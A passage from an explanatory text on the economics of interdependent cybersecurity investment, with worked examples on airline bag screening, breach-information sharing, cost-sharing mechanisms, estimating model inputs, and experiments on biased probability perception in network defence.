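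Kunreuther and Heal mention a narrower rule that would require airlines to screen only bags being transferred to other airlines. Suppose screening every bag costs an airline 120, the cost is proportional to the number of bags, and 30% of bags are transferred. The narrower rule costs each airline 36 and removes the indirect risk. Screening the remaining bags costs 84 and is worth 100 to the airline, so it screens them voluntarily. Without any rule, neither airline would screen any bags.

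### Sharing information

Firms can warn one another about attacks and software flaws at little cost. Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn found in 2003 that this can lower total cost while also lowering security. For example, suppose a firm has a 50% chance of a breach that would cost it 20. A monitoring system costs 4 and halves that chance, so the firm buys it and has a total expected cost of 9. If warnings from other firms reduce the chance of a breach to 35% without the system and 20% with it, the system saves only 3 in expected losses, so the firm drops it. Its total expected cost falls to 7, but its chance of a breach rises from 25% to 35%.

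| | Chance of a breach | Firm's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing, with monitoring | 25% | 9 |
| Sharing, without monitoring | 35% | 7 |

The firm is better off despite having more breaches, but its customers may not be. If each breach also costs them 30, their expected loss rises from 7.5 to 10.5, and this increase of 3 is more than the firm saves. A regulator should therefore look at who bears the cost of a breach before subsidising a sharing scheme, and may want to combine the scheme with a minimum standard.

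Firms often prefer not to disclose their breaches. Laszka and colleagues attribute this under-reporting to economic and privacy concerns. It makes it hard for outsiders to judge anyone's security. California law requires businesses to disclose data breaches, and Marotta and colleagues credit this law with a marked increase in the number of US cyber-insurance policies on offer in 2003.

### Industry bodies that refuse unsafe partners

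An industry association can set its own standard and shut out firms that do not meet it. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the International Air Transport Association (IATA) could require its members to screen all bags, and that members could refuse transfers from airlines that do not screen theirs. They cite a precedent in pricing, where IATA airlines would not honour another airline's ticket unless it followed the association's fare rules.

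Losing business works like a tax on unsafe firms. Suppose screening costs 150, A screens, and transfers from B to A are worth $R$ to each airline. B will screen to keep this business if $R$ is above 50. But accepting B's unscreened bags costs A an expected 200, so A's threat to refuse them is credible only if $R$ is below 200. Refusal is a weak threat against a partner that a firm cannot do without, such as a dominant cloud provider. An association could also use a safety rule to keep out competitors, so an outsider should check that the rule is about safety.

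### Why voluntary schemes run short of money or members

Associations usually cannot force anyone to join. In *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) proved that no system of taxes and rewards can, in every security game, achieve the social optimum, pay for itself and have every member participate voluntarily, because a firm that leaves still benefits from the security of those that stay.

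One of their counterexamples is a star network. Suppose the hub is a software supplier with four customers, and each of the five firms would lose 10 in a breach. The supplier's effort protects all five, while a customer's effort protects only that customer and the supplier. As before, a firm's probability of a breach is $e^{-F}$, where $F$ is the total effort protecting it, and each unit of effort costs 1.

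Without a scheme, there is an equilibrium in which the supplier spends 2.30, the customers spend nothing, and the total cost is 7.30. In the social optimum, the supplier spends 3.91 and the total cost falls to 4.91. But the supplier's own cost rises from 3.30 to 4.11, so it needs to be paid at least 0.81 to take part. If one customer leaves, the others will still want the supplier to spend 3.69. The departing customer's expected loss rises only from 0.20 to 0.25, so it will pay no more than 0.05 to stay. The four customers together will therefore contribute at most 0.20, which is at least 0.61 less than the supplier needs, although the scheme would save the group 2.39.

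Naghizadeh and Liu compare two well-known tax systems. The Pivotal mechanism charges each member for the difference its participation makes to everybody else's costs, and pays it if the difference is a saving. It guarantees that members want to stay. The Externality mechanism charges members in proportion to the benefit they get from others' spending, and always balances its budget. In the example, the two produce these payments:

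| | Supplier receives | Each customer pays | Shortfall | Customer's total cost inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | 3.20 | 0.02 | 3.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Externality | 3.13 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.25 |

Under the Externality mechanism, each customer is slightly better off than with no scheme, when its cost would be 1.00. However, a customer would be much better off still if it left the mechanism and the others stayed.

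Some groups avoid the problem. Naghizadeh and Liu found that members are more willing to stay if leaving would force them to invest heavily on their own, and that firms that depend heavily on others will sometimes pay those others to invest. But among similar firms whose own effort matters most to them, the two mechanisms came closest to working when the firms had little effect on one another, which also left less to gain. Where interdependence is strong, a scheme is likely to need compulsory membership or outside money. In the example, a government that covered the shortfall of 0.61 would spend much less than the group saved, but it would have to know everybody's costs. The Pivotal mechanism gets members to reveal their costs honestly, which is part of why it needs 3.11 from outside.

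### Moving before the attacker does

Huang, Naghizadeh and Liu (2023), in *Interdependent Security Games in the Stackelberg Style*, found that requiring firms to commit to their defences before attackers choose their attacks often lowers investment. In their model, all the defenders choose at the same time, and attackers see those choices before acting. Stronger defences lead attackers to try harder, so defenders who foresee this invest less.

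Suppose a software supplier's protection equals its own effort minus half the attacker's, and it wants 8 units. Its customer's protection equals the customer's own effort plus half the supplier's, and the customer wants 10 units. The attacker does not affect the customer directly. The attacker's effort is 4 plus half of the defenders' total. When the supplier moves first, it takes into account that each extra unit of its effort provokes half a unit of attack, which cancels a quarter of the added protection. If its benefit is the logarithm of its protection, it chooses 6 units of protection instead of 8.

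| Effort | All choose at once | Defenders move first |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 14.3 | 12.0 |
| Customer | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Attacker | 12.6 | 12.0 |

The customer has to spend more because it had been relying on the supplier. Huang and colleagues call such a firm an "exposed" free rider. In other cases, the extra effort by exposed free riders leads the attacker to try harder. Free riding falls for every defender when the attacker's influence is large compared with the defenders' influence on one another, or when one group of firms depends on a separate group that does not depend on it. When the attacker's relative influence is large, all the defenders also invest less, so a fall in free riding is not a sign of better security.

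In Varian's total-effort model, a defending firm that invests before the others can spend little and leave the work to them. Huang and colleagues, however, cite laboratory experiments in which moving in turn increased contributions to a shared good that required a certain total, possibly because the first person set an example.

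## Obtaining the inputs and testing the model against behaviour

The model builders chose most of the numbers in the examples so far. An analyst advising a real organisation has to estimate them, and then check whether people behave as the model predicts.

### How often attacks come and what they cost

Callegaro and colleagues cite IBM's figure of nearly \$5 million for the average cost of a data breach in 2024, over 10% more than the year before. A single firm can learn little from such an average, because a few very large losses can pull it far above the cost of a typical breach.

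Suppose 99 in 100 breaches cost \$150,000 and one in 100 costs \$85 million, for an average of about \$1 million. A firm that collects records of 50 breaches has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the expensive ones, in which case it would estimate the average cost at \$150,000. In the Gordon–Loeb example with a 60% vulnerability, that firm would invest nothing instead of \$145,000, and its expected total cost would be \$600,000 instead of \$390,000. A smaller error, such as estimating the loss at half or double its true value, would add only about \$30,000 to the expected total cost.

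Public records also omit some breaches, and the omissions are not random. Suppose 90 breaches in a year cost \$100,000 each and ten cost \$5 million each. If a database records 30% of the small ones and 90% of the large ones, it contains 36 breaches with an average cost of about \$1.3 million, while the true average is \$590,000. The database understates the number of breaches and overstates their average cost. These errors partly cancel in the total, so the recorded breaches account for 81% of all losses. But an analyst who multiplies the database's average cost by an accurate count of breaches will overestimate total losses by a factor of about 2.2.

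Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021) point out in *Network defense and behavioral biases* that the findings of investigations into successful breaches often come out only months or years later. Recent years can therefore look safer than they were.

The timing of attacks is easier to study than their cost. Callegaro and colleagues cite research in which a Hawkes process fitted breaches recorded by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a US non-profit, better than a model with independent arrivals. Some of the clustering in such records may simply reflect separate reports filed by many customers after one breach at their supplier. Callegaro and colleagues assume that the size of a loss does not depend on when attacks arrive, partly because too little data on losses is public.

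Breach records also combine the probability of an attack with the probability that it succeeds, which some models need separately. A 30% yearly chance of a breach could mean a 50% chance of an attack that succeeds 60% of the time, or a 33% chance of one that succeeds 90% of the time. If a breach costs \$2 million, the expected loss is \$600,000 either way. With Gordon and Loeb's first breach function, the best investment is also the same. With their second, it is about \$219,000 if attacks succeed 60% of the time and zero if they succeed 90% of the time. Logs of failed attacks can help separate the two probabilities, but a firm that blocks thousands of automated probes a day has to decide which of them count as attacks.

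### What a dollar of security buys

The breach function is probably the hardest input to estimate. An analyst would need to compare firms that spent different amounts but were otherwise alike. Firms often spend more because they are attractive targets or have just had a breach, so a simple comparison can make security spending look useless or even harmful. Woods and colleagues add that firms keep their security investments confidential, so the data is difficult or impossible for outsiders to get.

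Engineers can instead assess one component at a time. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020) suggests starting from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to rate software flaws. CVSS rates how complicated a flaw is to exploit as low, medium or high, and the paper cites work that converts this rating into a probability that an attack succeeds.

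Such a probability describes the system before any new investment, so the analyst still has to judge how quickly it would fall as spending rises. Errors also multiply along an attacker's route. If an attacker has to pass five links, and the analyst estimates the chance of passing each at 50% when it is really 60%, the estimated chance of passing all five is 3.1% and the true chance is 7.8%.

### How much organisations depend on one another

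Ordinary business records can show who is connected to whom, as the flight reservations did for Kearns and Ortiz, but not how much harm would pass along each connection.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, according to Microsoft. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the disruption was disproportionately large because many of them ran essential services for airlines, hospitals and banks. An analyst who measured dependence on a supplier by counting computers would have badly underestimated the danger.

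A good estimate of the damage from one failure is not enough to determine $q$ in the baggage model, which also depends on how often such failures happen. Because the CrowdStrike failure was not caused by an attack, it is evidence of how far the effects of a supplier's failure can spread, but not of how much a supplier's spending against attackers would protect its customers.

### Checking which numbers matter

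An analyst can save a lot of work by finding out which estimates could change the decision. In the two-airline example, also used in *You Can Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2002), the indirect risk is 0.2. Screening is worth $p(1-q)L = 80$ to an airline whose partner does not screen, less than its cost of 95, so there are two equilibria and the airlines may need help to reach the better one. If the indirect risk is 0.04, screening is worth 96, so each airline does best to screen whatever the other does, and no help is necessary. The switch happens at an indirect risk of 0.05, so the analyst only needs to know whether the true value is above or below that.

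The decision is even more sensitive to the direct risk, which is 10% in the example:

| Direct risk | Indirect risk 4% | Indirect risk 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | Neither screens | Neither screens |
| 10% | Both screen | Both screen, or neither does |
| 12% | Both screen | Both screen |

At 9%, the airlines are in a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to screen is not enough. Few data sets are good enough to tell 9% from 10%. To estimate a 10% yearly risk to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, an analyst would need about 3,500 yearly records from comparable firms. A measure that works in all the cases in the table, such as a requirement to screen, may therefore be safer than one that depends on a precise estimate.

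How losses combine also needs checking. Heal and Kunreuther contrast acid rain, whose damage adds up, with nuclear meltdowns, where a second meltdown would add nothing to the loss from the first. Suppose a country that takes no precautions has a 10% chance of causing itself a loss of 1000 and puts its neighbour at the same risk. If precautions cost 95, two neighbouring countries would both prevent acid rain but might both neglect their reactors.

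*BRAID* is unsuitable for finding the point where a second equilibrium appears, because the researchers trained it on games that seem to have only one.

### Do people invest when their partners' safety is at stake?

In *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games*, Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2009) tested this with 520 people, mostly undergraduates. The computer paired them at random for ten rounds and then gave them new partners. Each player started with 300 points and could invest 12 of them in protection each round.

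In one version, losses were certain. Each player lost 10 points if only one of the pair invested and 16 if neither did. Not investing saved a player 2 points if the partner invested and 6 if the partner did not, but the pair's combined result was best if both invested.

In the other versions, not investing created only a chance of a loss. The probability was 20%, 40% or 60%, and the loss was smaller when it was more likely, which kept the expected amounts roughly the same. Some players learned after each round what their partner had chosen, while others learned only whether they themselves had suffered a loss.

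Players invested 57% of the time when losses were certain. The table shows how often they invested when losses depended on chance.

| Probability and size of loss | Partner's choice shown | Partner's choice hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of losing 50 | 25% | 26% |
| 40% chance of losing 25 | 27% | 34% |
| 60% chance of losing 19 | 38% | 46% |
| All three together | 31% | 35% |

In equilibrium, players who care only about their own expected payoff and know that the tenth round is the last should never invest. People clearly invested more often than that, but their rates varied widely. Even when losses were certain, some invested about a tenth of the time and others almost always.

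The gap between certain and uncertain losses arose partly because players reacted to luck. A player who had not invested, but whose partner had, was less likely to invest in the next round if no loss had occurred. Hiding the partner's choice made little difference, although Kunreuther and colleagues had expected it to reduce investment.

They had also predicted that people would invest more when losses were more likely, and the difference between 20% and 60% is statistically significant. But the expected payoffs were not quite equal across the probabilities. When the partner invested, not investing saved a player an expected 2 points at the two lower probabilities and only 0.6 at the highest. This weaker temptation not to invest may account for some of the extra investment.

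Real attacks on a well-run organisation are much less likely than the experiment's 20% a round and can be ruinous, while the players could lose only part of a small stake. The experiment is good evidence that chance makes cooperation harder, but it doesn't test tipping, because every version of the game was a prisoner's dilemma.

### How people misjudge probabilities

The models usually assume that people treat a 1% risk as exactly 1%. In many experiments, people instead act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this a central part of prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. A common formula for it, by Drazen Prelec, turns a true probability $p$ into a perceived one:

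$$w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\alpha}}.$$

People perceive probabilities correctly when $\alpha$ is 1 and distort them more as $\alpha$ falls. At $\alpha = 0.6$, a 1% chance feels like 8% and a 90% chance feels like 77%. People correctly perceive only a probability of about 37%.

Security spending depends on how large a reduction in risk feels. At $\alpha = 0.6$, cutting a risk from 10% to zero feels like a cut of 19 percentage points, while cutting it from 50% to 40% feels like only 6. People with this bias therefore overvalue eliminating a small risk and undervalue reducing a moderate one.

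Hota and Sundaram (2015), in *Interdependent Security Games on Networks under Behavioral Probability Weighting*, worked out how such weighting affects the total-effort, weakest-link and best-shot games. In their total-effort game, each participant chooses a level of protection between 0 and 1, and the probability that an attack on a participant succeeds is one minus the average protection level of that participant and its neighbours.

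In one example, full protection would cost each of six participants 30% of the loss from an attack. The table compares equilibrium attack probabilities when each participant has two neighbours and when each has four.

| Perception of probabilities | Two neighbours | Four neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate ($\alpha = 1$) | 0% | 100% |
| Mildly distorted ($\alpha = 0.8$) | 69% | 96% |
| Strongly distorted ($\alpha = 0.4$) | 86% | 93% |

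With two neighbours, a participant's own protection counts for a third of the average, which is enough to make full protection worthwhile for anyone who perceives the risk accurately. People with distorted perceptions can remain at a fairly high risk because a small reduction doesn't feel worth its cost. Full protection by everybody is still an equilibrium for them, but no longer the only one.

With four neighbours, a participant's own protection counts for only a fifth, so participants who perceive the risk accurately buy none and every attack succeeds. Distorted perceptions of the risk help slightly here, because they make a chance of avoiding an otherwise certain loss feel valuable. Hota and Sundaram conclude that this bias makes a network safer when the network has enough links and the risk is very high.

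In a best-shot game, the bias rules out an equilibrium in which nobody invests. But at $\alpha = 0.6$, a biased investor protecting the group would buy full protection only if it cost less than about 83% of the loss. At prices between 83% and 100% of the loss, the investor buys too little, and above 100%, the investor buys some protection even though none is worth its price.

### Spreading defences over a network

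Probability weighting can also lead a defender to invest in the wrong place. Abdallah and colleagues model a system as an attack graph, a map of the steps an attacker could take from one component to another. The attacker takes the route with the highest chance of success.

Suppose an attacker must cross one shared link, then either of two branches with two links each, then another shared link. Spending $x$ on a link multiplies the attacker's chance of passing it by $e^{-x}$. A defender with 3 units should put them all on the shared links, which cuts the attacker's chance of success to $e^{-3}$, or 5.0%. A biased defender with $\alpha = 0.5$ puts 1 unit on each shared link and 0.25 on each of the four branch links. The attacker crosses only one branch and so faces only half of the branch spending, which raises the chance of success to $e^{-2.5}$, or 8.2%. The biased defender prefers this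 plan because they overestimate how much the first small amount of protection on each link achieves.

Woods and colleagues tested the idea on 91 students at Purdue University. Each student had 24 units of defence to place on the links of a network, against a computer that always attacked the weakest route. They played ten rounds on each of five networks. One round of each task counted for payment, and the students earned about \$20 on average.

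In the first network, two routes joined before the target and shared the last link. Putting all 24 units on that link would stop 73% of attacks, while spreading them evenly over the five links would stop 55%. 26% of the students put all their units on the shared link. On a second network with the same shape but less effective defences, 16% did. On both networks, about 40% of the students put less on the shared link than even a very strong distortion of probabilities could explain.

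Two other habits explained many of these choices. Some students spread their units evenly, which Woods and colleagues call naive diversification. On a network with one link that was never worth defending, 46% of the students put an average of more than one unit on that link. Others preferred to stop the attacker early or late on the route, although a link's position did not affect the chance of success and the students learned the result all at once.

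The evidence for probability weighting is mixed. Woods and colleagues measured each student's $\alpha$ in a separate task where the students chose routes as attackers. Students who perceived probabilities more accurately tended to put more on the shared link in the first two networks, as the theory predicts. But when the analysis accounted for the other habits, the relationship was no longer statistically significant in the first network and was weak in the second.

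On a network with one long route and one short one, students with more accurate perceptions put less on the long route, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The measure of $\alpha$ from the attack task also had no significant correlation with a standard measure from choices between lotteries, although the two should have correlated if both tasks measured the same stable trait. Woods and colleagues suggest that the attack task may partly have measured cognitive ability.

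Students put more on the shared link as they gained experience in the first two networks, so practice and a clear map of the bottlenecks might help real managers too. But spreading defences makes more sense outside the laboratory, because a company, unlike the students, may not know every route an intruder could use to bypass its supposed bottleneck. Some spreading can be best even when the map is complete. In a third network, where the first few units on each link were especially effective, the best plan put only about 16 of the 24 units on the shared link.

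Human attackers also have biases. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), researchers had people attack a network containing triggers meant to exploit those biases. Attackers who encountered the triggers aimed a smaller share of their commands at machines on the true route to the target. They also did not get as far into the network, though this difference was barely statistically significant. A defender who assumes that attackers never make mistakes may therefore miss cheap ways to mislead them.

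### How firms set their budgets

Woods and colleagues report that, as of 2021, people rather than algorithms still made most decisions about infrastructure security. Managers used tools that estimate how likely an attacker is to breach each component, then interpreted the results themselves. Old components in connected systems made automation difficult. Woods and colleagues also cite evidence that security experts rely on their own judgement even when more accurate advice from an algorithm is available.

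Managers start from probabilities, as the models do. The next step in the Gordon–Loeb model is to compare the last dollar spent with the loss it prevents, but there is little sign that firms do this routinely. The managers Woods and colleagues describe also do not seem to calculate how attackers or partners will respond.

Surveys of spending cannot settle whether the model matches firms' behaviour. Callegaro and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 55% of respondents reported that budgets for protecting industrial control systems had risen substantially over the previous two years. Firms might spend more because expected losses have risen, because a regulator requires it or because their competitors are doing so. Respondents to such surveys may also work for firms that take security unusually seriously.

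A better test would look at how a firm's security budget responds to a particular change. If a firm sets aside a fixed share of its computing budget for security, its security spending will rise when it buys more computers, even if its expected loss stays the same. A firm that follows the Gordon–Loeb model would spend more only if the extra money reduced expected loss by more than it cost.

### Whether a model's advice beats a simpler rule

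The trial on the Los Angeles metro is the closest thing to a field test of a security game's recommendations, but it did not test the simple rule of sending officers to the most crowded places. There seems to be no comparable trial of a model for setting security budgets.

Such a trial would have to be large. If a model's advice cut a firm's yearly chance of a breach from 10% to 5%, researchers would need to follow about 430 firms in each of two groups for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the advice cut the chance from 2% to 1%, they would need about 2,300 in each group. They would also have to persuade firms to accept a budget chosen by somebody else and to report their breaches honestly.

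A simple rule can do well even when a model is correct. In the Gordon–Loeb example, a firm that always spent a quarter of its expected loss on security would come within about 1% of the lowest possible total cost for any expected loss between \$300,000 and \$1.2 million. The rule does worse with the second breach function. At a vulnerability of 90% and an expected loss of \$900,000, the firm would spend \$225,000 when the best investment is zero, adding about \$35,000 to the total cost. Whether the model is worth the extra effort therefore depends mainly on the shape of the breach function, which few firms know.

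A model that nobody has tested in the field can still be worth using. With the two-airline model, an analyst checks whether screening costs more than the airline's own expected loss, which somebody comparing total budgets might overlook. The model also shows that an exact figure for the indirect risk may not matter. Zhu makes a similar case for games in which everyone chooses once and knows everything about the other players. Zhu says these games treat time simplistically but bring out principles such as the value of unpredictable defences.

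Decision-makers may trust a precise answer more than its inputs justify. An analyst can reduce this risk by telling them the range of inputs over which the recommendation holds, and by writing down the model's predictions in advance. For example, a firm that expects its supplier's new defences to halve the number of infections arriving from the supplier can count those infections before and after the change.

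### Using language models to build the games

Building a game by hand takes skill and time. Zhu proposes that large language models could translate a game into working software and help generate defence policies. AI agents could also use a language model instead of a fixed formula to reason about an opponent, and Zhu outlines versions of the Nash and Stackelberg games in which they do this. The proposal is conceptual and covers running defences more than deciding how much to spend on them.

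An analyst who asks a language model to write such a program can test it on cases with known answers. In the two-airline example, the program should find two equilibria when screening costs between 80 and 100. A program that passes may still have the wrong players, payoffs or order of moves for the real problem, so somebody who knows the organisation has to check those too.

Zhu also describes attackers as increasingly intelligent and strategic. To include this in an investment model, an analyst has to express it as a number, such as the attacker's cost per attempt. Changing that number can reverse the model's advice, as halving the cost did in Ebel and Mitra's example.
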